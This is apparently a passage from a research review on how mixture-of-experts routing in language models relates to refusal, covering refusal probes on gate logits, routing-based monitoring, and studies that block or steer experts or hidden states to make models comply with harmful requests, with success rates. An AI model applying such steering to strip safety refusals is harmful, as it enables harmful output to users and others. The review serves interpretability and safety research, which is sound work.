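A linear probe on gate logits multiplies each logit by a coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Because $z = Wh$, the probe with coefficients $a$ and constant $b$ is

$$a^\top z + b = a^\top W h + b = (W^\top a)^\top h + b.$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on $h$, the router's input, with coefficients $W^\top a$. Every linear probe on one layer's logits therefore has an exact equivalent on that layer's router input. The reverse is not true, because many probes on $h$ use directions that $W$ discards. The argument also applies to logits averaged over tokens, centred logits, and routers that add a learned constant.

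A hidden-state probe does not necessarily score higher than a logit probe in practice. A Mixtral logit probe fits 8 coefficients and a hidden-state probe fits 4,096, so with a few hundred prompts the logit probe may overfit less and do better on new ones. A neural network trained on the logits can also find patterns that a linear probe on $h$ misses, although a suitable network trained on $h$ could find them too. Logits from all layers together may also hold information that is missing from the hidden state at any one layer.

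If a linear probe on the logits succeeds, refused and answered prompts must differ within the row space of $W$, so something correlated with refusal reaches the router. It could be the coming refusal, the harmfulness of the request or its subject.

### How much of the hidden space reaches the logits

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits each hidden state into two perpendicular parts. The "router-visible" part lies in the span of the rows of the router's weight matrix $W$ and determines the logits. The "router-blind" part is the remainder, which $W$ maps to zero.

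If a refusal direction were random, the expected share of its squared length in the visible part would be $E/d$, assuming that no row of $W$ is a linear combination of the others. The rows of $W$ then span $E$ of the $d$ dimensions, and we can choose the axes so that the first $E$ cover that span. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1, and by symmetry each has an expected value of $1/d$, so the first $E$ add up to $E/d$ on average. The standard deviations below follow from the same geometry, and Ye and colleagues list the dimensions of the last three models.

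| Model | Experts per layer ($E$) | Hidden dimension ($d$) | Expected share ($E/d$) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 4,096 | 0.20% | 0.10 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 2,880 | 1.11% | 0.28 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 4,096 | 3.13% | 0.38 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 6.25% | 0.76 points |

If 10% of the squared length of Qwen3's refusal direction lay in the visible part, that would be about five standard deviations above $E/d$, the share expected for a random direction. This would still be weak evidence of a special link with refusal, because directions computed from real hidden states are not random. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the dimensions with the largest activations, with an average correlation of about 0.6 across six models. The share for almost any contrast between two sets of texts might therefore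 exceed $E/d$. A fairer test would be to compute the share for several unrelated contrasts, such as cooking against sport, and check whether the share for refusal is unusually high compared with theirs.

Prediction can still be accurate when the share is small. Suppose refusal shifts Mixtral's hidden state by 10 units and exactly the expected share falls in the visible part. The visible shift is then $10\sqrt{8/4096} = 0.44$ units. If prompts of the same kind vary normally along that direction, the AUROC is 0.94 for a standard deviation of 0.2 and 0.62 for a standard deviation of 1.

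### What the router-blind part carries

The blind part does not affect which experts are chosen in its own layer, but those experts process it and the residual stream carries it forward, so it can influence later routers. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that a change to the hidden state that leaves one layer's logits untouched can still shift the logits in later layers, because the layers in between transform it.

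Ye and colleagues measured this hand-off by training probes to predict which expert gets the highest score. Probes trained on the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Probes trained on the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65–75% of the time and the current layer's about 67% of the time, although the blind part cannot influence the current layer's choice. The 67% accuracy must therefore come entirely from correlation between the two parts, and a refusal probe can succeed for the same reason.

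In the middle layers, language, token identity and position were mostly in the blind part, which may be partly due to its size. In Qwen3 the blind part has 1,920 dimensions and the visible part has 128, so the blind part would hold more information about most features even if they were spread at random. Comparing the visible part with random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the gap is due to the router. Routing may still reveal a prompt's wording. One layer's logits may contain little information about the input token, but Nuriyev and Kulp's reconstruction of input tokens suggests that the selections from many layers together identify it well.

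Combinations of experts across layers can be much more specific than single experts. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert in each of layers 8–16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens, then grouped the tokens that followed identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. To find the source of this pattern, they also clustered the visible and blind parts separately. Samples of ten tokens from a cluster contained an average of 4.3 different tokens for the visible part and 1.1 for the blind part, so the blind clusters were mostly repetitions of one word.

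This suggests that a refusal predictor should use many layers and allow for interactions between them. A refusal signal that the layer 20 router discards may appear in the layer 21 logits, and a path through several layers may single out one kind of case even if each expert on it handles several kinds. However, the groups that Ye and colleagues describe concern the meaning and function of words, and nobody has shown that a path corresponds to refusal.

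Researchers also disagree about what such patterns mean. According to *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), some see experts as interpretable specialists, while others argue that their apparent specialisation merely reflects the geometry of the hidden states. A successful refusal predictor would fit either view, because the logits are a linear function of the hidden state in both.

### A measured comparison on a different task

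Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, directly compared probes on the router's input, logits and output. Their probes detect errors in reasoning, not refusal. They used 290 pairs of worked solutions, in which one solution has a correct step where the other makes its first error. The model read each solution up to that step, and the probes had to classify the step as correct or erroneous using values from one middle layer. They kept all examples from the same problem together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The table gives AUROC. The text baseline uses counts of words and word pairs in the step.

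| Model | Router input | Gate logits | Routing weights | Text of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.750 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.901 | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.743 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.704 | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.873 | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.743 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.872 | 0.818 | 0.743 | – |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 0.865 | 0.831 | 0.688 | 0.743 |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | 0.862 | 0.826 | 0.733 | 0.743 |
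| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.837 | 0.801 | 0.715 | 0.743 |

In every model, probes on the logits scored lower than probes on the router's input, as expected from the linear argument, but only by 0.02 to 0.06. In GPT-OSS 20B, 32 directions out of 2,880 kept 89% of the input's advantage over guessing. The share $E/d$ is therefore a poor guide to how well a logit probe will perform.

Top-k selection discards much more information. In GPT-OSS 120B, the AUROC was 0.860 for the logits, 0.704 for the routing weights and 0.670 for a list of the selected experts alone. In three of the six models with a text baseline, word counts outperformed the routing weights. If the same holds for refusal, studies that record only the selected experts could miss a signal that is clear in the logits.

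The logits beat the text baseline by 0.057 to 0.150, but that baseline uses only the step, not the problem it belongs to. In a separate matched comparison on Qwen3, text features reached 0.795 and routing features 0.777, a difference that could be due to chance. Du and colleagues also stress that probes can read a signal from the logits even if it doesn't affect the model's judgement.

### Predicting behaviour from logits in MASCing

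*MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to predict a chat model's behaviour from routing. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. For each prompt token, the LSTM takes the gate logits of all layers, standardises them within each layer, and compresses them to 16 numbers per layer. After the last token, it outputs a probability that the chat model will show a given behaviour. The labels come from the chat model's own answers under greedy decoding.

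| Contrast | Models | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests and successful multi-turn jailbreaks | 7 | 91.5–94.5% | 0.938–0.972 |
| Answered and refused requests for adult content | 4 | 91.8–93.4% | 0.945–0.975 |
| Political questions on which the model takes no position or takes one | 4 | 79.3–87.2% | 0.911–0.962 |

The scores come from a held-out 20% of the same data. They are high partly because of who supplied the prompts in each class.

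In the first contrast, the refused requests are single instructions from AdvBench, while the jailbreaks are conversations from another collection. Length or the number of turns alone might separate them. Te Lintelo and colleagues themselves warn that a predictor trained on one source per class can learn the topic instead of the behaviour.

The second contrast is closer to a test of refusal because both classes contain requests for adult content. But the answered class also includes general reasoning tasks, and the refused class includes harmful requests on other subjects. These additional prompts can be classified by topic alone. If they make up half of each class, a predictor that classifies them perfectly but performs at chance on the adult-content requests would have 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.875. Under the same assumption, the reported AUROC range of 0.945–0.975 corresponds to about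 0.78–0.90 on the adult-content requests alone. That would be well above chance, but a classifier that uses only the prompt text might match it.

The political contrast has the same structure. If half of each class consists of additional prompts that the predictor always classifies correctly, its accuracy on the political questions falls to between 59% and 74%. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest that this contrast is hard because different phrasings of one question can lead to different behaviour, and because some answers open with a disclaimer before choosing an option, so the decision may come only after the prompt.

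Their labelling also makes refusal easier to predict than it would be in practice. They count an answer as a refusal only if a phrase match, a trained classifier and a language-model judge all agree, and they exclude answers on which the checks disagree. This leaves few borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to predict.

For Phi-3.5-MoE and Qwen3, te Lintelo and colleagues also trained simpler predictors on the same logits. The table gives the predictors' accuracy on the adult-content contrast.

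| Predictor | Phi-3.5-MoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.0% | 93.4% |
| LSTM with the tokens in random order | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| Small neural network on averages over the prompt | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Linear classifier on averages over the prompt | 79.1% | 83.5% |

Averaging over the prompt and using a linear classifier lowered the score by 13 points in one model and 10 in the other. The position of a routing pattern in the prompt therefore seems to help with prediction, although it could help identify the prompt's source as well as the behaviour that follows. The linear classifier scored only 4 to 9 points above the 75% that a classifier might reach just by recognising the additional prompts.

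All these comparisons use routing, and none includes a predictor based on the text or the hidden states. They therefore show that gate logits can forecast behaviour on these data, but not that routing is a particularly good predictor of it.

### Detectors of harmful prompts

Detectors that use a model's internal values usually use its hidden states. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes one that arranges hidden states by prompt, token and dimension, compresses the array to 20 components, and trains a small classifier to recognise jailbreaks. No detector based on routing alone appears to have been published. Siddiky found modest differences in Mixtral's expert selections, but they would be a weak basis for one.

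The main practical advantage of gate logits is their small size. Mixtral's 32 routers produce 256 logits per token from hidden states that total 131,072 numbers. A company that wanted to monitor conversations could store the logits in about 0.2% of the space the hidden states would take. This would be worthwhile if the logits predicted refusal nearly as well as the hidden states do. The results of Du and colleagues make that plausible but do not establish it.

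### What a sound test would require

No published study of refusal appears to combine outcome labels, held-out topics and the baselines needed to interpret a score. The probes of Du and colleagues come closest in design but predict reasoning errors rather than refusal. The predictor in *MASCing* uses the right kind of outcome but is not compared with a text or hidden-state baseline.

For each topic, a test would start with some prompts that the model tends to refuse and some that it tends to answer, ideally with both harmful and harmless prompts in each group. The experimenter would sample perhaps 20 responses to each prompt at the model's normal settings and have judges label them as refusals, partial answers or full answers, with humans checking a subset. This gives an estimate of $r(x)$ instead of a single label, with a standard error of at most about 0.11 for 20 responses. Ambiguous responses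 should stay in the data.

The experimenter would then train on some topics and test on others, keeping paraphrases, translations and jailbreak versions of a request on the same side of the split. The experimenter should also hold out at least one whole benchmark, because the harmfulness probes that Wang and colleagues tested did far worse on benchmarks they had not been trained on.

Each predictor needs the same prompts, the same splits and a comparable amount of tuning.

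| Input | What the comparison with gate logits shows |
|---|---|
| Word counts, length and number of turns | Whether the logits add anything to surface wording |
| The full text, through a separate language model trained on the same labels | Whether they add anything to the meaning of the prompt |
| Hidden states entering the same routers, at the same tokens | How much refusal-related information the routers discard |
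| Selected experts only | How much depends on margins and on experts that do not run |

The second baseline, a separate text classifier, is the most demanding. Gate logits in a large model reflect a good deal of language understanding, so they may easily predict refusal better than word counts do. If the classifier does equally well, the logits may contain only information that any capable reader could infer from the prompt.

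Studies should report AUROC within topics as well as overall. If a model refuses 95% of the prompts on one topic and 5% of those on another, and the two groups are equally large, a predictor that uses only the topic has an AUROC of 0.95 overall but 0.5 within each topic.

AUROC measures ranking only, so the test also needs a measure of calibration, meaning whether the model refuses about 70% of the prompts that receive a predicted probability of 0.7. A predictor that gives 0.60 to every refused prompt and 0.55 to every answered one has a perfect AUROC but nearly useless probabilities. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $q_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

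$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - y_i)^2.$$

It rewards sharp predictions as well as calibrated ones, so a plot of predicted against observed refusal rates should accompany it.

Calibration also depends on how common refusals are. Many training sets contain about as many refusals as answers, but ordinary users send mostly harmless requests. Suppose a predictor is well calibrated on balanced data and gives a prompt a refusal probability of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of prompts in actual use lead to refusal, and refused and answered prompts otherwise look the same, those odds fall by a factor of 99 and the correct probability is about 0.08.

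## What changing the route does to refusal

Gate logits could give well-calibrated predictions of refusals without contributing to them, but an intervention can test whether routing contributes. The experimenter changes which experts run, keeps the request and the model's weights the same, and compares the answers with those the model gives under its normal routing. If refusals become rarer, the change in routing is the cause. The role of any one expert is harder to establish.

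### Necessary, sufficient and specific

An expert is necessary for a refusal if the model would have answered the same request without it. It is sufficient if adding its contribution makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. Its effect is specific if changing the expert affects refusal but leaves other abilities mostly intact, and changing a comparable expert does not have the same effect.

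Researchers often test necessity and sufficiency with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying values from an answered request into a refused one tests whether the replaced values were necessary for the refusal. Copying from a refused request into an answered one tests whether the copied values are sufficient to cause a refusal. The two tests can give different results, as a made-up model with two relevant experts shows.

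| How the two experts produce a refusal | Remove one expert | Add one expert to an answered request |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | The model still refuses | The model refuses |
| Both are needed | The model answers | The model still answers |

Removing experts one at a time would miss both experts in the top row. That case is realistic because training pushes MoE models to use their experts evenly, and Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that a model can often fall back on similar experts when one is unavailable.

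*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the effect activation patching measures for one component includes its interactions with the rest of the model. In a well-studied circuit in the small model GPT-2, components whose importance depended on other components looked either irrelevant or more important than they were.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that if changing a set of components shifts a model's behaviour on average, this shows only that the set is one way to control that behaviour, and other components may control it equally well. The masking experiment in *SAFEx*, for example, does not show how Qwen3 produced the refusals that remained.

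### Blocking an expert brings in another

A router must still pick $k$ experts when an experimenter blocks one of them, so the next-ranked expert takes the free place. Take the four-expert layer used earlier, with logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, $k = 2$, and weights normalised over the selected experts. Experts 1 and 2 run with weights of 0.731 and 0.269. With expert 1 blocked, experts 2 and 3 run with weights of 0.622 and 0.378. Writing $e_i$ for the output of expert $i$, the layer's output changes by

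$$-0.731\,e_1 + 0.353\,e_2 + 0.378\,e_3 .$$

If blocking expert 1 makes the model refuse less often, expert 1 may have promoted refusal. But its replacement, expert 3, may also oppose refusal, or expert 2 may oppose it and now have more weight. Suppression tests measure the combined effect of these changes. Blocking expert 4 would change nothing, since it was not running.

The replacement may also be poorly suited to the token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training loss, which scores only the route a token takes, so training never directly evaluates the alternatives. But a new route is not always worse. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS 20B, and this changed how often the models solved competition mathematics problems. They take this as a sign that some of the original routes were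 poor choices.

### Steering through the choice of experts

Fayyaz and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether the choice of experts affects refusal, using a method called SteerMoE. They took harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public dataset in which people labelled answers as safe or unsafe, and paired each question once with its unsafe answer and once with a refusal. They ranked experts by risk difference on the response tokens, then favoured or excluded sets of highly ranked experts on every token while the model ran, without changing its weights.

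The refusals came from a list of 12 stock sentences, while the unsafe answers varied with the question. An expert could therefore rank highly just because it processes apologies. In Qwen3, the word "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most associated with safe responses.

A test in other languages suggests that wording is not the whole explanation. Steering experts chosen from English data alone lowered GPT-OSS 120B's share of safe responses to 315 harmful requests from 100% to 90.2% in Italian and from 99.4% to 87.9% in Thai. In English, the share fell from 99.7% to 94.3%. Experts that only process English apologies should not affect responses in Italian or Thai, unless the model reasons in English before it answers.

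The table gives the percentage of safe responses to plain harmful requests, before and after steering toward unsafe behaviour.

| Model | TDC2023 (100 prompts) | MaliciousInstruct (100) | AdvBench (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74 → 39 | 66 → 25 | 82 → 52 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 98 → 62 | 100 → 88 | 100 → 74 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 → 80 | 100 → 84 | 100 → 92 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 99 → 89 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 95 |
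| OLMoE | 100 → 94 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 92 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The largest drop was 41 points, for Mixtral on MaliciousInstruct. This suggests that the original routing mattered for many of Mixtral's safe responses but almost none of GPT-OSS 20B's. In every model except Mixtral, most responses stayed safe on all three benchmarks.

The labels come from Llama Guard 3, a classifier that detects unsafe text, so a response labeled safe is not always a refusal. An incoherent answer would normally count as safe too. Damage that turned answers into nonsense would therefore make the drops in the table look smaller.

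Steering in the safe direction had little room to improve responses to plain requests, because five of the six models already answered at least 98% of them safely. Mixtral improved by 3, 14 and 4 points on the three benchmarks. The largest gain was 20 points, for Qwen3 on 60 jailbreak prompts, where safe responses rose from 4 (7%) to 16 (27%). This is the closest the study comes to testing whether the favoured experts are sufficient to produce a safe response. In most cases they were not, since 44 of the 60 responses were still unsafe.

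Fayyaz and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 100 harmless instructions containing misleading verbs, such as a question about how to capture precious moments. Every model complied with all of them in every condition. However, the researchers detected refusals by phrase matching, so a wrong or evasive answer would have counted as compliance.

Another language model also rated the fluency of answers to harmless prompts, and scores stayed between 96 and 100 out of 100. It was instructed to ignore factual accuracy and success at the task. General question answering was tested with a reading-comprehension benchmark, but only in the separate experiment on faithfulness to documents. So the safety experiments show that the steered models still wrote grammatical text, but not that they kept their knowledge or reasoning ability.

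### Whether random experts had the same effect

Fayyaz and colleagues compared their chosen experts with random ones only in GPT-OSS 120B, on 50 prompts from AdvBench. They report that safe responses fell to 0% with the chosen experts but stayed at 100% with three random sets of the same size and with a set of the lowest-ranked experts.

That 0% is hard to interpret. In another comparison on 50 AdvBench prompts, steering this model lowered safe responses only to 90%, and adding a jailbreak prompt lowered them to 0%. If the random sets ran without the jailbreak prompt, the fair comparison is 100% against 90%, a difference of five responses out of 50 (p = 0.06, exact McNemar test). If they ran with it, the fair comparison is 100% against 0%.

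Random experts are also a weak control if they seldom run. An expert's risk difference can't exceed the larger of its two activation rates, so the top-ranked experts must be fairly active on at least one kind of response. A typical expert in GPT-OSS 120B processes 3.1% of tokens. If the chosen experts each processed 30%, blocking them would change about ten times as many selections as blocking a random set of the same size.

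*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports the effects of blocking single experts in a model with more than 1,000 experts per layer. Blocking one linked to time words lowered the probability of those words by 33.7%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But blocking an expert linked to number words also had no effect, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. The random expert may have had no effect for the same reason. A better control would use experts that the router selects about as often as the target expert, and ideally ones whose removal changes the layer's output by a similar amount.

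This control is missing for Mixtral, where SteerMoE had its largest effect, and from Siddiky's suppression tests. A Mixtral expert processes about a quarter of the tokens on average, so blocking random experts there might also reduce refusal.

### Whether routing identifies the experts that carry refusal

Marbut and colleagues began with what experts add to the residual stream rather than how often the router selects them. They computed a refusal direction from the full output of a layer, and others from the outputs of its experts alone. They compared how strongly each direction changed the model's answers. If experts with a large routing difference are responsible for refusal, refusal directions computed from their outputs should be effective.

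Marbut and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE with and without a system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's request. They compared no system prompt, a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a longer prompt with safety guidelines. The main measure was the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answered in full.

In gpt-oss, a few experts ranked first in their layer much more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or the reverse. But ranking first means very little in this model, because the router weights the selected experts almost equally. The four selected experts together receive 15% of the routing probability on average, compared with 12.5% if all 32 experts had equal shares. The first expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, a gap of about 0.1 in their logits. After normalisation, the first has about 26% of the weight in the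 combined expert output and the fourth about 24%.

Counting all four selected experts spreads the routing differences over more of the model and raises their entropy by 38%. In OLMoE the rise is about 44%, averaged over the three system prompts, while in Mixtral entropy hardly changes because the differences were already spread widely. Part of the rise is automatic, since differences can appear in more experts when more are counted per token. Still, a map of first-ranked experts makes refusal-related routing look more concentrated than it is.

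The next table shows the correlation, across all experts, between an expert's routing difference and the refusal score after steering with that expert's direction. It also shows success rates, which are averages from a preliminary test on 25 harmful requests.

| Model | System prompt | Rank correlation | Success, experts chosen by routing | Success, random experts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
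| gpt-oss-20b | None | −0.21 | 32% | 12% | below 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Short | 0.32 | 20% | 10% | below 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Long | −0.02 | 19% | 13% | 0.02 |
| Mixtral | None | 0.16 | 25% | 23% | 0.20 |
| Mixtral | Short | 0.08 | 4% | 21% | 1.00 |
| Mixtral | Long | 0.21 | 6% | 13% | 1.00 |
| OLMoE | None | 0.10 | 27% | 28% | 0.74 |
| OLMoE | Short | 0.28 | 33% | 27% | 0.23 |
| OLMoE | Long | −0.35 | 41% | 41% | 0.35 |

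A lower refusal score after steering means a stronger effect, so a useful routing measure should give consistently negative correlations. Six of the nine correlations are positive. The strongest of the nine accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks.

Experts chosen by routing beat random ones only in gpt-oss, which is surprising because ranking first brings an expert so little extra weight in that model. One possible explanation is that a small, consistent shift in the logits reflects refusal-related information in the hidden state, even though it barely changes what the experts contribute. Marbut and colleagues suspect that the results were weak overall because their routing measure mainly found experts that detect harm.

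Gate logits could still correlate with refusal across prompts, because the correlations in the table compare experts with one another. An expert's logit could predict refusal accurately even if the expert's output does little to change refusal.

### How much of the refusal signal passes through the experts

Steering with the full layer's direction made the models answer between 66% and 94% of the harmful requests. Marbut and colleagues express the other results as a percentage of that effect and call this percentage recovery. They tested the expert-level method both with a search for its own best layer and token position and with the location chosen for the full layer. The last column, calculated from their results, subtracts the requests that the unaltered model already answered.

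| Source of the direction | Location | Average recovery | Recovery above the unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Free | 78% | 73% |
| All selected experts in a layer | Free | 78% | 72% |
| One expert | Same as for the whole layer | 54% | 45% |
| All selected experts in a layer | Same as for the whole layer | 61% | 48% |

The subtraction matters most for OLMoE, which answered 64% of the harmful requests with no system prompt and no steering. Whole-layer steering raised this to 90%, so without the subtraction, a method that did nothing would have scored a recovery of 71%.

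The averages also combine very different results from different models. At the whole layer's location, a single expert recovered 95–100% of the effect in OLMoE. In Mixtral it recovered 49%, 9% and 1% under the three system prompts, which is no better than leaving the model unaltered. The 78% figure for a single expert comes from a search for the best candidate, and individual results range from 27% to 112%. It shows that a well-chosen expert can carry a strong refusal signal, but it doesn't show that a typical expert does.

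The layer equation helps to explain the gap between experts and the whole layer. Let $r$ be the residual stream that enters the layer, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the combined output of the experts, and let $\Delta$ stand for the average on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The whole-layer direction is then

$$v = \Delta r + \Delta a + \Delta m .$$

Expert-level directions are built only from expert outputs, which correspond to $\Delta m$. Marbut and colleagues conclude that the missing part of the effect comes from refusal signal that bypasses the experts.

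It does bypass the experts in that layer, but $r$ also contains the outputs of experts in every earlier layer. An expert near the start could write a refusal signal into the residual stream, which would then carry it past all later experts. In most settings, expert-level steering worked best earlier in the model than whole-layer steering did. That would make sense if several layers add to the signal and the residual stream accumulates it. The gap therefore shows that one layer's experts do not hold the whole signal, but it does not show that attention produced the rest.

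The system prompts give more direct but still incomplete evidence about attention. At the whole layer's location, average recovery fell from 76% without a system prompt to 54% with the short one and 43% with the long one. After subtracting the unaltered models' answers, the decline is smaller, from 55% to 47% and 36%. Information from a system prompt can reach later tokens only through attention. Marbut and colleagues propose that experts store the refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention carries refusal in response to the system prompt. The decline is clear in gpt-oss and Mixtral but not in OLMoE. Testing the idea would require isolating the attention output as was done for the expert outputs.

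Two further results are evidence against the existence of a small group of refusal experts that act independently. In seven of the nine settings, the expert whose direction was closest to the whole-layer direction was not among the candidates chosen by routing, because its routing difference was too small. When Marbut and colleagues combined two promising single-expert directions in gpt-oss, the success rate fell to 5% or less. The effects of single experts do not simply add up, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn about this kind of interaction.

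### Changing the hidden state while keeping the route

The opposite experiment holds the route fixed and changes the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues applied four steering methods developed for dense models to Mixtral. The average success rate was 9.5%, but rose to 51.8% when they kept the unaltered model's routing decisions. Unaltered Mixtral complied with 12.0% of harmful requests in their main evaluation, so the methods had almost no effect when steering could change the route.

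Let $Y(s,r)$ be the success rate, where $s$ is 1 if the hidden state is steered and $r$ is 1 if the route may change with it. If the 12.0% also applies to this comparison, then

$$Y(1,0) - Y(0,0) = 51.8 - 12.0 = 39.8,$$

$$Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) = 9.5 - 51.8 = -42.3 .$$

Steering the hidden states while keeping the original route raises compliance by about 40 points, but letting the route change cancels the gain. There is no result for $Y(0,1)$, in which the original hidden states take the changed route. That condition would show whether the new route affects compliance on its own or only interferes with the steered hidden states.

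The result supports the view that the model computes refusal or compliance inside the experts, because Mixtral went from refusing to complying without its tokens changing routes. But Fayyaz and colleagues changed Mixtral's behaviour by changing only the route. The two results are compatible if the model's refusal behaviour can change through more than one mechanism. They rule out any account in which only the route matters or the route never matters.

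Zhang and colleagues also tested six models with a procedure that keeps only the part of the steering that does not directly change routing and corrects any routing change that builds up in later layers. Average success rose from 14.6% to 53.3%, with gains of 20 to 64 points. In Mixtral, the procedure kept the cosine distance between the original and steered logits at or below 0.004 in the 16 layers the paper lists, compared with a peak of 0.119 in layer 27 without it.

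This comparison isolates routing less cleanly than the first because the procedure also resets part of the hidden state to its original value, which affects what the experts and later attention layers receive. Router weights and activations tend to be largest on the same dimensions, so the reset may preserve information that matters for much more than routing. Repeating the procedure with a randomly chosen part of the hidden state, equal in size, would test this.

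Preserving routing also helps steering that targets behavior other than refusal. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, the same type of steering with preserved routing raised the models' average accuracy from 41.0% to 58.6%. A standard steering method that did not preserve routing raised it to only 42.2%. Unplanned changes of route may therefore disrupt many kinds of steering, probably because they send tokens to experts less suited to them.

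### General damage as a rival explanation

A routing intervention might reduce refusal simply because unsuitable routes disrupt the model's computation. That alone wouldn't explain why a damaged model would give harmful answers instead of nonsense. Refusal, which models learn mostly in the later stages of training, may be more fragile than the ability to write about a subject. Mild damage could then remove some refusals and leave the text fluent.

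*SafeStart* (2026) finds that methods that run fewer experts per token to save time also reduce safety, even though they do not select experts based on any link with refusal. This suggests that a drop in refusal after an intervention is weak evidence that the affected experts have a special role in refusal.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced several interventions in six models, then measured general ability on 228 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

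| Intervention | Average MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| Steering with preserved routing | 67.8% |
| Standard steering of the hidden state | 65.7% |
| SteerMoE, with a jailbreak prompt | 64.5% |
| *SAFEx* masking | 50.1% |

The routing interventions clearly harmed general ability, although the jailbreak prompt may explain part of the loss for SteerMoE. Steering with preserved routing also lowered ability by 10 points, so a loss of ability does not by itself show that changing the route caused it. Masking so few experts in *SAFEx* may have caused such a large loss because its selection method does not exclude experts that also process ordinary text.

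Fluency is a poor substitute for a test of ability, because a model can easily write a grammatical answer that is wrong. Fayyaz and colleagues found almost no loss of fluency in their steered models, while Zhang and colleagues found a loss of 13 points on MMLU with a version of the same method, though the set-ups differ.

Another sign of damage is the share of answers that Marbut and colleagues labelled as non-responses, such as incoherent text. The percentages below are for gpt-oss-20b, with all three system prompts combined.

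| Condition | Refusal | Full response | Non-response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole-layer steering | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| One expert, free location | 15% | 58% | 27% |
| One expert, whole layer's location | 3% | 38% | 59% |

The last condition left just 3% of refusals, the fewest of any condition, but most of its answers were non-responses, so counting only refusals overstates its effectiveness. Many of these non-responses contained the model's private reasoning, which the user should not see, so steering seems to have disrupted other behaviors from chat training along with refusal. This damage does not occur in every model, since OLMoE gave at most 7% non-responses in any condition.

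Damage to experts can also disrupt attention. In many transformers, the first token draws a large share of the attention at every later position, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that these sinks depend on very few experts, and that removing those experts reduced attention to sink tokens by around 90% or more. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), links the loss of these sinks to worse coherence, reasoning and output quality. If a safety-associated expert also belongs to this group, it would appear to control refusal even though the whole model depends on it.

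Smaller routing changes also affect attention. In *Attention-Aware Routing*, Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) trained only a model's routing parameters. Routing changes in one layer strengthened the attention sinks in the next. On OLMoE, their method scored 3.37 points higher on a mathematics benchmark than ordinary training of the routing parameters, so a change in attention is not always harmful.

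Changing the route can change refusal even if no expert promotes refusal. If the change shifts attention in later layers, the final tokens of the prompt may receive less information about the harmful part of the request or about the system prompt. An experimenter could test this by changing the route while holding the later attention patterns at their original values. If the refusals returned, the effect had passed through attention. Neither Fayyaz and colleagues nor Marbut and colleagues report such a test.

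An experimenter can test whether blocking safety-associated experts affects refusal specifically, without tracing every path through the model. The test is to block increasing numbers of these experts and, separately, of random experts with the same activation rates, then plot the fall in refusal against the fall in exam scores for both groups. If general damage explains the effect, the two curves should roughly coincide. If the safety-associated experts have a particular role in refusal, blocking them should reduce refusal more than blocking random experts does, for the same fall in exam scores.

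## How fine-tuning moves routing and refusal together

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or teaches it to refuse. Unlike blocking an expert or holding a route fixed, it changes the model's weights, and routing and refusal often shift together as a result. Both depend on the same hidden states, so their shifting together does not mean that one causes the other.

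### Routing can drift while the router stays fixed

Training can change refusal through the router's matrix $W$, through the experts, or through attention and the earlier layers, which determine the vector $h$ that the router receives. Since the gate logits are $z = Wh$, training changes them by

$$\Delta z = (\Delta W)\,h + W\,\Delta h + (\Delta W)(\Delta h).$$

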